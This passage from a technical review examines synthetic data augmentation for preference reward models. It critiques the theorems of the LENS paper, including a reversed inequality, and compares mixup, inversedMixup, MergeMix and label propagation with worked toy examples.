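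This is useful evidence that, for most pairs, the autoencoder keeps the information the head uses to tell good responses from bad ones, even though it compresses 4,096 numbers into 16. The 6.1% of pairs that changed order don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing for pairs with small margins. At the same rate, about 430 of the 7,000 synthetic pairs in an eightfold run would have the opposite order from their seeds.

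However, the 93.9% figure measures how often the head ranks a synthetic pair the same way as its seed pair, not how often the copied label is correct. If the head ranked the seed pair against its annotator, a synthetic pair can count as preserved even though its copied label is wrong according to the head's scores. Tao and colleagues don't report how often the head's rankings match the annotators' on the seed pairs. They took those pairs from the training set, so the head had probably already been trained on many of them, which would widen its margins.

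The head also has to extrapolate to synthetic points, because all 100,000 of its labels belong to embeddings of real text. More data narrows the range of heads that fit, but those that remain can still disagree, as the gentle and steep heads do. Scoring with a head that takes the same embeddings as input can confirm that the features it relies on remain after decoding, but not that a person would prefer one synthetic point to the other.

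The LENS encoder uses the labels, so a better test would swap the labels of some seed pairs before encoding them. If the head then ranked the synthetic pairs by the swapped labels, their order would come from the encoder rather than the responses. If the order still followed the responses, the 93.9% figure would be much stronger evidence that copied labels stay correct.

### Theorem 2: when more pairs should help

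Correct labels would not be enough to make synthetic pairs useful, since they could still add nothing or pull the head towards unrealistic embeddings. Theorem 2 is about the result of training. It concerns the estimation error, which is the population loss of the trained head minus the population loss of $r^*$. For a head trained on $N$ seed pairs, Tao and colleagues take a standard bound from learning theory:

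$$\text{error}_{\text{seeds}} \le \frac{S}{\sqrt N}, \qquad S = C\sqrt{d + \log(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates of the embedding (4,096), and $C$ depends on the design of the head. For a head trained on $kN$ pairs, of which $N$ are real, their bound has two parts:

$$\text{error}_{\text{augmented}} \le \frac{S}{\sqrt{kN}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{B}{N^p}.$$

The first part is error due to chance, which shrinks because the dataset is larger. The second is bias, which arises because synthetic points do not follow the distribution of real embeddings. The factor $(k-1)/k$ is the synthetic share of the data. The exponent $p$ describes how quickly the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls with more training embeddings.

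Dividing the second bound by the first gives

$$R(k, N) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, N^{1/2-p}, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{S}.$$

As $k$ grows, the chance error shrinks toward zero and the ratio approaches $\rho N^{1/2-p}$. If this limit is below 1, the augmented bound is the lower of the two once there are enough synthetic pairs.

Tao and colleagues estimated the constants by experiment. They trained autoencoders on 100 to 100,000 embeddings, and the reconstruction error fell with an exponent $p$ of about 0.26. They obtained $C \approx 0.24$, which makes $S$ about 15.4, from heads trained on 100 to 50,000 real pairs, and $B \approx 5.63$ from heads trained with twofold augmentation. The limiting ratio is therefore about $0.366\,N^{0.24}$.

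### The reversed inequality

The rest of the proof solves for the dataset sizes at which this ratio is below 1.

| Step | In symbols | With the measured constants |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $\rho N^{1/2-p} < 1$ | $0.366\,N^{0.24} < 1$ |
| Divide by $\rho$ | $N^{1/2-p} < 1/\rho$ | $N^{0.24} < 2.73$ |
| Raise to the power $1/(1/2-p)$ | $N < (1/\rho)^{1/(1/2-p)}$ | $N < 65.59$ |
| The paper's last step | $N > (1/\rho)^{1/(1/2-p)}$ | $N > 65.59$ |

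Tao and colleagues reverse a "less than" sign when they raise both sides of an inequality to a power, but the sign should stay because both sides are positive and so is the power. The same line explicitly assumes that $1/2 - p$ is positive. They then calculate the threshold correctly, but conclude that 66 seed pairs are enough for augmentation to help. The condition actually holds for 65 pairs or fewer.

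The ratio at several sizes shows how far the two conclusions are apart.

| Seed pairs | Ratio at fourfold augmentation | Limiting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| 50,000 | 4.19 | 4.92 |

At 1,000 seed pairs, the bound for the augmented head is almost twice the bound for the head trained on seeds alone. Once the limiting ratio reaches 1, no number of synthetic pairs brings $R$ below 1. Even when the limiting ratio is below 1, bringing $R$ below 1 can take many synthetic pairs. With 50 seed pairs, the augmented bound is lower only above roughly 220-fold augmentation.

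This is because real data improves the head faster than it improves the autoencoder. Going from 100 to 10,000 seed pairs divides the seeds-only bound by 10 but divides the bias of the synthetic pairs by only 3.3, so the bias becomes larger relative to the bound as the dataset grows.

If $p$ were above 1/2, the bias would shrink faster than the seeds-only bound, so the ratio would fall as $N$ grows and the direction stated in the theorem would be right. With $\rho$ at 0.366, the ratio would be below 1 at any size. According to a note at the end of the proof, the condition might hold only for small $N$ when $p$ is 1/2 or more, which is also backwards.

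The reversed step is in the second version of the paper, dated 14 October 2025, which appears to be the latest. In their abstract on the NeurIPS site, Tao and colleagues still claim a theoretical guarantee of better generalization.

### Would a better autoencoder rescue the theorem?

A better autoencoder would not necessarily push $p$ above 1/2, because the proof already overstates how quickly the bias shrinks. By Theorem 1, a synthetic point can lie as far as $L_g t + \epsilon$ from its seed. In the proof of Theorem 2, Tao and colleagues replace this whole distance with a quantity that falls as $N^{-p}$, though only $\epsilon$ depends on $N$. LENS adds the same amount of noise whatever the size of the dataset, so the part of the distance due to noise does not shrink as $N$ grows.

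The reconstruction error cannot fall indefinitely either, unless real embeddings lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions. The measured exponent of 0.26 is for the average *squared* error. If the squared distance falls as $N^{-0.26}$, the distance falls only as $N^{-0.13}$. The bias would shrink even more slowly if the smoothness exponent $\alpha$ were below 1.

The fitted constants imply that augmentation made the loss on held-out human comparisons worse at every size from 100 to 50,000 seed pairs. Since $B$ comes from the measured errors of heads trained with twofold augmentation, putting the constants back into the formulas roughly recovers those errors. At 1,000 seed pairs, this gives an estimation error of 0.81 with augmentation and 0.49 without.

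That is weak evidence, because the fits look poor. At 100 seed pairs they give the unaugmented head an estimation error of 1.54, more than twice the total loss of a head that scores every response equally (0.69). A value that high could come from a badly overconfident head or a badly fitted curve, and Tao and colleagues don't list the individual measurements. A higher loss also wouldn't rule out the gains in gold reward, because best-of-16 sampling depends only on which response the head ranks first, while the loss also rises when the head is overconfident.

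### Copies are not independent observations

The term $S/\sqrt{kN}$ has a separate fault that correcting the inequality doesn't fix. It treats all $kN$ pairs as independent draws, though only $N$ of them have their own human judgement.

With no noise and perfect reconstruction, every synthetic pair is identical to its seed. Duplicating the dataset this way doesn't change the average loss of any head, so the best-fitting head and its error stay the same. But the bias is zero, so the bound becomes $S/\sqrt{kN}$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The bound must be wrong, because it implies that duplicating a small dataset often enough would produce a perfect reward model.

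The same problem arises with images. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that altered versions of a picture would have independent labels only if a different annotator labeled each one. In practice, one person labels the original, and researchers assume that the label applies to the altered versions. For preferences, copied labels can differ greatly from independent ones. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer the first response in a pair. Eight new annotators would cast, on average, about seven votes for it and one against. If eight copies instead share one annotator's label, there is a 12% chance that all eight favor the second response.

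Counting copies as new observations also creates false confidence. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) explains that treating $K$ copies as independent amounts to raising the probability of the one real observation to the power $K$. Suppose a pair's margin is either 2 or −2. One label in favour of the first response supports a margin of 2 by odds of 7.4 to 1. Eight copies of that label, counted as eight labels, would support it by almost 9 million to 1.

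In *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Nabarro and colleagues put the effective sample size of $B$ altered versions of one example somewhere between 1 and $B$, though they think the notion of an effective dataset size is flawed here. An image has infinitely many slightly rotated versions, and counting each of them would outweigh everything else the model assumes. At the lower end of the range, where $k$ copies count as one observation, the augmented bound in Theorem 2 becomes $S/\sqrt N$ plus the bias, which can never be below the bound for the seeds alone. The theorem therefore needs the copies to carry some extra information, and any information beyond the annotator's choice comes from the assumption that nearby pairs have the same order.

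### Upper bounds do not rank the errors

Even if the inequality were right and the copies were independent, the proof would fall short, because Tao and colleagues divide one upper bound by another and treat the result as the ratio of the errors. An upper bound only limits how large an error can be. At 1,000 seed pairs, the bounds are about 0.49 for the head trained on seeds and 0.93 for the head with unlimited augmentation, but the actual errors could be 0.4 and 0.2. To prove that augmentation helps, they would have to show that the seeds-only error is at least some value and that the augmented error is below that value.

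Under the corrected version of Theorem 2, LENS loses its guarantee above 65 seed pairs, but it isn't necessarily harmful there. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) give the same warning about their own bound, which covers image classifiers trained partly on generated pictures.

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, give a more careful theory for generators that learn only from the training set they are meant to enlarge. They bound the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its true error, using one term for the difference between real and generated data and another for how strongly the generated samples depend on individual training examples. For learning algorithms that are stable enough, they find that augmentation speeds up learning only if the difference between the real and generated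 distributions shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. This condition is the counterpart of requiring $p$ above 1/2. Neither of the two kinds of generator they analyse meets it in their bounds. They also prove that augmentation can still help by a constant factor when the training set is small and the classifier overfits badly.

Unfortunately, the result doesn't carry over directly to LENS, although the setting is similar, with a large head and a small seed set. Zheng and colleagues measure the difference between distributions by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. A synthetic embedding practically never coincides with a real one, however close it is, so for LENS the total variation is at or close to its maximum of 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The Wasserstein distance that Tao and colleagues use suits the problem better because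 it takes into account how far apart the embeddings are.

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani and colleagues (2025) build a theory on that distance and predict that test error first falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows, so there is a best mixture. Theorem 2, by contrast, guarantees an improvement at every $k$ above some threshold. The LENS experiments don't show which is right, because they stop at eightfold augmentation, while scores are still rising.

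The measured gains in gold reward don't depend on any of these proofs. Tao and colleagues found an improvement at every size they tried, from 100 to 50,000 seed pairs, and Theorem 2 does not explain it. Longer training may explain it, because they train the head for up to 20 passes over the data, so an eightfold dataset allows eight times as many updates. Kua and Song found that ordinary image changes, such as crops and flips, reached most of the largest gains when they allowed the same number of updates, in experiments with four generators, four classifiers and six image datasets. Extra updates can't fully explain the LENS gains, because adding noise directly to the embeddings also allows more updates but hardly raised the score. Training a head on the seeds alone for as many updates would show how much of the gain is not due to longer training.

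## Mixup: blending two points and their labels

Mixup takes a weighted average of two labelled points and uses the same weights to average their labels, whereas LENS gives a synthetic pair the same label as its seed. The blended label is reliable only if the true label changes linearly between the two points. When researchers turned blended text embeddings back into sentences, many of the sentences did not fit their blended labels. Training on such labels still raised accuracy when labelled examples were scarce.

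### How blending works

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the method for classifiers. From two labelled examples it makes a third:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label, written as a list of class probabilities. If the label for a cat is (1, 0) and the label for a dog is (0, 1), a blend of the two with $\lambda = 0.75$ has the label (0.75, 0.25). The method draws the mixing ratio $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. All ratios are equally likely when $\alpha$ is 1, while a small $\alpha$ puts most blends close to one of the two originals.

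On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. It helped more when the labels were unreliable. After Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the final error was 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% with mixup. The ordinary network had memorised nearly all the random labels, while the mixup network had fitted few of them. This result is a reason to try mixup on preferences, where annotators often disagree.

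### A blended label for a preference pair

Because a preference label belongs to a pair, the natural thing to blend is two whole pairs. In the toy example, annotators preferred the long response in pair A and the short one in pair B. Suppose we list the long response first in both pairs and write the label as the probability that the first response is better. Pair A then has the label 1 and pair B has the label 0. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the blend is

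| | Pair A | Pair B | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | (1, 3) | (5, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Second response | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| First is better | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

This is the synthetic pair S from before, which would have the label 1 if it inherited the label of pair A. For a margin $m$ between the first and second response, the loss with the blended label is

$$-0.75\,\log s(m) - 0.25\,\log s(-m),$$

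which is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. The gentle head gives S a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.56, while the steep head gives it −1 and a loss of 1.06. With the inherited label, the losses would be 0.31 and 1.31. Both labels favour the gentle head, but the blended one does so half as strongly.

The 0.75 could mean that three quarters of annotators would prefer S1, or that all annotators would agree and there is a 75% chance they would choose S1. The loss is the same either way, and no annotator has supplied evidence for either reading.

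The result also depends on the order in which we list the responses in each pair, which is arbitrary. If we list the preferred response first in both pairs, both labels are 1, so the blended label is also 1. The blended points are then (2, 2.5) and (2, 1.5). This pair differs half as much in length as S, yet its label is more certain. Both versions use the same two human judgements and the same ratio, and the mixup formula gives no reason to choose one over the other.

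### What averaging takes for granted

Suppose that reward changes linearly between any two embeddings:

$$r(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x') = \lambda r(x) + (1-\lambda) r(x').$$

The margin of a blended pair is then $\lambda m_A + (1-\lambda) m_B$. If both seed pairs list the preferred response first, both margins are positive and so is the blended one, so the label has the right order. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels out because both points in the blended pair use the same $\lambda$.

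But no linear reward fits the toy example. In a linear function of $u$ and $v$, extra length would change the score by the same amount for every question, whereas the annotators liked it in pair A and disliked it in pair B. The gentle head is linear along the line from A+ to B−, so its score of 1.5 for S1 is the weighted average of 3 and −3. It is not linear along the diagonals used in the other arrangement. Averaging the scores would give the blend in that arrangement a margin of 2, but the head gives it 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference instead of 88%. The steep head is not linear even from A+ to B−, since it scores S1 at −1.5.

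Averaging labels can also be wrong when the reward is linear, because the logistic function is curved. Suppose two seed pairs have margins of 6 and −6, and the blend weights them 75% and 25%. A linear reward gives the blend a margin of 3, which implies a 95% preference probability, but the blended label is about 75%. Averaging the margins would avoid this error, but annotators supply only choices.

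Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, give a lower limit on the error for targets that are real numbers, as rewards are. If the true function curves upward with a strength of at least $\rho$, the blended target is too high by at least

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\|x-x'\|^2.$$

This minimum is largest halfway between the points, and doubling the distance between them quadruples it.

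An example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the target $x^2$. Halfway between −1 and 1, the blended target is 1, but the correct target is 0. Averaged over all pairs of inputs and all mixing ratios, the blended targets are too high by 2/9. Training on them would therefore move a model away from $x^2$ even if it already computed $x^2$ exactly.

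As a remedy, *RegMix* (2021) proposes blending only points that are close together. *C-Mixup* (2022) favours pairs of examples with similar targets, but this is hard to apply to preferences because the target would be the reward, which nobody knows before training. Blending nearby points requires only the distances between embeddings. It is safer, but the blends stay near points that already have labels, so they cover less of the embedding space.

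Mixup may still help when some blended labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes over the data. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes, which did not happen with ordinary training. They explain that the network first learns the patterns that are correct in most blends and only later fits the errors. If so, a short run can show a gain even when many labels are wrong.

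### Manifold intrusion

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, describe a more serious failure. An equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, but its label is half 1 and half 5. They call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of valid examples among all possible inputs. They prove that linearity fails here. A valid example has exactly one class, so if a blend of two classes is itself a valid example, its mixed label must be wrong. A classifier then cannot fit both the real 8s and the blend.

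Blending two points with the same label can also produce a wrong label. In an example from *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022), the points −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 belongs to another. Blending the outer two equally gives 0, which mixup wrongly assigns to their class. The same could happen with preferences if annotators prefer the long response at $u = 1$ and $u = 3$ but the short one at $u = 2$. Blending the outer pairs equally would then produce a pair at $u = 2$ whose label wrongly favors the long response.

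On an artificial dataset of two circles, mixup lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Sohn and colleagues propose estimating the density of each class across the space and labeling each blend by the relative densities at that point. This method does not apply directly to preferences, because "preferred" is not a class of responses.

Intrusion is much harder to notice in a blended text embedding than in a blended image, because anyone can look at the image and see the 8, while the embedding is only a list of numbers.

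### inversedMixup: decoding the blends

*inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns blended embeddings into readable sentences by connecting two language models. BERT, a small model, converts each sentence into an embedding and learns to classify it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model that generates text, turns embeddings back into sentences. A single-layer network called the adaptor links the two by converting a BERT embedding into the kind of vector Llama takes as input for a token.

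The adaptor first learns from a large collection of unlabelled text. BERT embeds a sentence $x$ as $h$, the adaptor converts $h$ to $A(h)$, and Llama receives this vector inside a prompt that asks for the original sentence. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log P(x \mid A(h)),$$

so that Llama becomes more likely to reproduce $x$. Only the adaptor changes at this stage.

Kong and colleagues then train BERT on the labelled examples of the actual task. This shifts BERT's embeddings, so they retrain the adaptor to match, and they alternate between these two steps. Finally, they blend the embeddings of two labelled sentences, and Llama writes a new sentence from the result. A language model picks a class for that sentence from a list with short descriptions, and this label replaces the blended one. BERT then trains on the new sentences together with the originals.

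The following examples come from TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. The ratio is the weight of the first question.

| Ratio | First question | Second question | Decoded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | state where the Battle of Bighorn took place (location) | word for a newborn kangaroo (entity) | name of a four-legged animal in North America (entity) |
| 0.5 | what the Milky Way is (description) | year of Mercury's discovery (number) | name of "this planet" (entity) |
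| 0.9 | average speed of horses at the Kentucky Derby (number) | meaning of Phi Beta Kappa (description) | average speed of a taxi in New York City (number) |
| 0.9 | state with the motto "Live free or Die" (location) | Elvis Presley's age at death (number) | motto of the US Air Force (description) |

Kong and colleagues count all four as manifold intrusion. They call the first and third cases "inside", because the decoded question belongs to one of the two original classes, and the other two "outside", because it belongs to neither. The distinction matters because the labels can be wrong by very different amounts. The taxi question's blended label is nearly right, at 90% number and 10% description, while the Air Force question's label puts no weight on the correct class.

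### How often the blended label fails

To measure how common intrusion is, Kong and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o whether the blended label of each of 100 decoded TREC sentences was appropriate and, if not, to choose a class. The chosen class showed whether the intrusion was inside or outside. Intrusion became less common as the ratio moved from an even blend towards one of the originals. Inside cases were generally more common than outside ones, though the shares of the two types did not vary regularly with the ratio.

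The judge had to give a yes-or-no answer about a mixed label, but a normal question usually has just one type, so a strict judge could reject almost every even blend. The sample is also small. If half of 100 sentences showed intrusion, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The authors inspected examples themselves, but the measured rates depend on ChatGPT-4o, which can misclassify a sentence.

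The decoder can also make mistakes. Llama always produces a sentence, even if the blended embedding is far from any real text's embedding, so the Air Force question may reflect the decoder's error rather than the blended embedding itself. Kong and colleagues tested the decoder on unblended sentences and found that a reconstruction was about as similar to its original as another sentence of the same class. That may be accurate enough to preserve a sentence's topic, but it would be a poor basis for checking preferences, since two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic and may differ only in one false claim.

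Kong and colleagues also trained BERT on decoded sentences with either blended or reassigned labels. Reassigned labels gave higher accuracy at every ratio they tried, which suggests that blended labels often fit the decoded sentences badly. But the reassigned labels also reflect what the labelling model learned about question types, so the gain does not come purely from removing intrusion.

The main experiment covers three tasks: sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, TREC questions into six types, and AG News stories into four topics. The table shows the percentage classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

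| Task | Labelled examples per class | No augmentation | Mixup | inversedMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| | 10 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| | all | 69.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| TREC | 1 | 36.8 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| | 10 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| | all | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| AG News | 1 | 70.1 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| | 10 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| | all | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 |

Ordinary mixup helps on every task when there are one or ten examples per class and hurts on every task when BERT has the full training set of about 5,000 examples. This suggests that blended labels can be useful when training data is scarce, even if many of them are wrong. Decoding and relabelling does better than ordinary mixup in every row, though often by a small margin. Kong and colleagues tested the difference at one, five and ten examples per class and found it statistically significant in five of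 the nine comparisons.

A stronger language model did not reliably improve the results. When Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o in place of Llama, accuracy with one example per class stayed at 54.9% on Yahoo and fell from 77.7% to 69.4% on AG News. Results with so few examples vary by several points between runs, so the drop doesn't prove that ChatGPT-4o was worse.

All three tasks are topic or question classification, where each sentence has its own class, and none involves preferences between two responses. The experiments show that blended text embeddings can decode to sentences that don't match their labels, but not how often a blended preference label would be wrong.

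### MergeMix: the mixing ratio as a preference signal

*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies blending to preference training for models that answer questions about images. It replaces part of one image with part of another, then uses the original image as the winner and the mixed one as the loser. Both images have the same reference answer, and training makes that answer more probable with the original than with the mixed image. No person compares the two, because the original is always the winner.

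The mixing ratio $\lambda$, roughly the share of the original image that remains, sets how large the difference should be. If $d$ is the scaled difference between the average log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the loss is

$$-\log s\big(d - (1-\lambda)\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ the loss subtracts 0.1 from the difference, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it subtracts 0.5. A heavily altered image should therefore score below the preferred image by a larger margin. The paper's pseudocode subtracts $\lambda$ instead of $1-\lambda$, which would make the margin smaller for heavily altered images.

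Jin and colleagues tested whether the ratio tracks preference by having several large models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5, score mixed pairs made at different ratios, and they included a human-expert baseline. Scores rose with the ratio for "nearly all evaluators", which fits the equation and not the pseudocode. Jin and colleagues conclude that the ratio could stand in for human-annotated rewards. However, the trend is unsurprising, because an image that keeps more of its original content is easier to answer questions about. It doesn't show that the ratio could rank two different answers to the same question.

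MergeMix improved scores only slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning without mixed images. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model LLaVA scored 65.57 at the start, 66.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.40 after MergeMix. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-VL were 61.19, 63.66 and 64.07.

A rising average can also occur alongside many wrong labels. Suppose judges score mixed images on a ten-point scale, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 at each ratio, averaging 5 at a ratio of 0.5 and 7 at a ratio of 0.9. With 100 images at each ratio, the difference between the averages would be about seven times its standard error, so the trend would be clear. But if we picked one image at random from each group and labelled the one with the higher ratio as better, the label would contradict the judges' scores about 24% of the time.

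The TREC examples show the same thing on a small scale. Intrusion is less common at a ratio of 0.9 than at 0.5, but of the taxi and Air Force questions, both from a ratio of 0.9, only the taxi question has a nearly correct label. When the reward is curved, neighbouring blends tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many training pairs as random errors partly would.

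## Label propagation from nearby labelled examples

Label propagation assigns a synthetic point's label using only the point's position, whereas mixup computes the label from how the point was made. The label comes from nearby labelled examples, either directly or through other unlabelled points. A point made right beside its seed gets the seed's label, so propagation can differ from copying it only for points farther away. Three studies have applied propagation or related methods to language models, but all three labelled real text.

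### The classic algorithm

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced label propagation in 2002 for datasets in which a few points have labels and most do not. As Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, describes it, every point becomes a node in a graph, and the weight of the edge between two nodes falls with the distance between them:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

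The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the labels stop changing:

1. Give each node the weighted average of its neighbours' labels.
2. Reset the labelled nodes to their known labels.

Without the second step, the human labels would gradually wash out. Zhu proves that the procedure reaches the same answer from any starting values, provided every connected part of the graph contains a labelled point. In that answer, the label $f_i$ of each unlabelled node is the average of its neighbours' labels:

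$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} f_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

With labels of 0 and 1, $f_i$ is also the probability that a random walk from node $i$, favouring edges with large weights, reaches a node labelled 1 before one labelled 0. A propagated label of 0.9 therefore describes the graph around a point, not the share of annotators who would agree with the label.

Real unlabelled points make label propagation effective. Two handwritten 2s can differ greatly pixel by pixel, but a large collection usually contains a chain of other 2s between them, each similar to the next, and the label can spread along that chain.

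### A graph with one synthetic pair

Each node in this graph is a whole preference pair. Three nodes come from the toy example: A at $u = 1$, B at $u = 5$ and the synthetic pair S at $u = 2$. Suppose the graph also contains an unlabelled real pair C at $u = 3$. As in the mixup example, we list the long response first in every pair, so A has the label 1 and B has the label 0. Listing the preferred response first would again make every label 1.

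Let the distance between two pairs be the difference in $u$, and choose $\alpha$ so that the weight is 1/2 at distance 1. The weight at distance $d$ is then $2^{-d^2}$.

| Edge | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A–S | 1 | 1/2 |
| S–C | 1 | 1/2 |
| A–C | 2 | 1/16 |
| C–B | 2 | 1/16 |
| S–B | 3 | 1/512 |

The averages for the two unlabelled pairs are

$$f_S = \frac{256 + 256 f_C}{513}, \qquad f_C = 0.1 + 0.8 f_S.$$

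Starting both at 0.5 and updating S before C in each round gives

| Round | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| end | 0.91 | 0.83 |

S therefore gets a label of 0.91 in favour of the long response. An inherited label would be 1, and mixup gave 0.75.

The effect on C is more worrying, because the label of a real pair can depend on which seed someone chose to copy. C lies halfway between A and B, so its label would be 0.5 without S. Adding S raises it to 0.83, although no annotator has judged anything new. A matching copy of B at $u = 4$ would bring C's label back to 0.5.

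In Zhu's experiments with real data, graphs that linked each point only to its nearest neighbours tended to perform better than graphs that linked every point to every other. Zhu's explanation is that even weak edges between different classes connect them too strongly. A synthetic point in an empty region can create the same kind of false connection between classes.

One remedy is to propagate labels among the real pairs before labelling the synthetic ones. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) derives a formula that labels a new point without recomputing the other labels. In the example, averaging over the graph once the real pairs are labelled gives S a label of 0.75 and leaves C at 0.5.

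### A point beside its seed

If S moves to $u = 1$, where it coincides with A, its label becomes 0.98. The label is slightly below 1 because C still has some influence. Halving $\alpha$ reduces the weight of the edge from S to C from 1/16 to 1/65,536, and the label of S then rounds to 1.00. If the graph links each point only to its nearest neighbour, S gets exactly the label of A, so propagation gives the same result as copying but takes more computation.

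When $\alpha$ has its original value, even this exact copy raises C's label from 0.5 to 0.66, because A's judgement now reaches C by two routes. As in the second LENS theorem, a duplicate counts as extra evidence.

Propagation is useful when a synthetic pair has drifted from its seed. If we moved pair A four units to the right, it would land on pair B. Its inherited label would still favour the long response, but its propagated label would be 0.02. This could matter for LENS, whose autoencoder doesn't reproduce embeddings exactly and might return a point closer to another seed than to its own. If the inherited and propagated labels disagreed, that would be a reason to drop the pair.

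Such a check depends on the human labels being reliable, since the classic algorithm never changes them. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that can, by choosing the labels $\hat y$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{labelled } i} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2.$$

The first term keeps each label close to the annotator's choice $y_i$, and the second keeps the labels of neighbours similar. With a large $\mu$, neighbouring labels can override the annotator's choice. That would help where the annotator made a mistake, but it could also change a correct label on an unusual prompt.

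The check also depends on the distances. Bengio and colleagues show that methods relying on local similarity suffer from the curse of dimensionality, needing very many examples when the data lie near a strongly curved surface with many dimensions. Ordinary distance also counts differences unrelated to reward. *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this second problem in propagating a few human-assigned rewards through recorded robot movements. Its method learns how much each part of the robot's state and action should count by predicting every known reward from the others.

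### Replacing the graph with one direction

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do not use distance at all. They train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, on 500 human-labelled pairs. The vector $h$ belongs to the last token of a prompt and response and comes from layers just past the middle of the language model. The probe returns

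$$f(h) = s(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, and training minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\log f(h_i^+) + \log\big(1 - f(h_i^-)\big)\right],$$

which pushes $f$ towards 1 for preferred responses and towards 0 for rejected ones. Galatolo and Beloucif then apply the probe to 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF without using their human labels. In each pair, the response with the higher $f$ counts as preferred. Since $b$ is the same for both responses, this depends only on the sign of $w \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$, so the probe reduces all 500 judgements to a single direction $w$.

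Despite the paper's title, this procedure differs from Zhu's. Unlabelled pairs don't affect one another's labels, and a pair's distance from the seeds doesn't matter. The procedure trains a small scorer, whose labels are more like teacher labels than propagated ones.

In the toy example, a probe with a single direction, like any linear reward, cannot rank both seed pairs correctly, whereas the graph can favour long responses in one region and short ones in another. But the probe can label pairs far from every seed, as long as the same direction still separates good responses from bad ones there.

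On HH-RLHF, the probe matched the annotators' choice in 57–62% of pairs, depending on the language model. Language models asked to judge the pairs directly did no better than chance, at 47–51%. Galatolo and Beloucif regard the probe's accuracy as close to the human ceiling because annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time.

The ceiling could be considerably higher than the 63% agreement rate. If annotators split 75.5% to 24.5% on every pair, two of them would agree 63% of the time, but a scorer that always predicted the majority choice would match 75.5% of individual labels. If annotators were instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, both the agreement rate and the ceiling would be 63%. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. At 60% accuracy, about 20,000 of the 50,000 labels contradict the annotators.

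Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs whose two responses were similar in length. They suggest that these are the most subjective cases, but the pattern would also appear if the probe relied partly on length. When the probe had to classify a single response as preferred or rejected, its accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower than on pairs, so it would be a poor way to label synthetic points one at a time.

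How clearly embeddings separate preferred from rejected responses also depends on the language model. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from diverse populations, the two kinds of response had clearly different average vectors in a pretrained model, but much or all of that difference disappeared in the version trained to be a chatbot. LENS takes its embeddings from a chatbot model, which may have lost distinctions that matter to some groups of people.

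### How much of the gain comes from the labels

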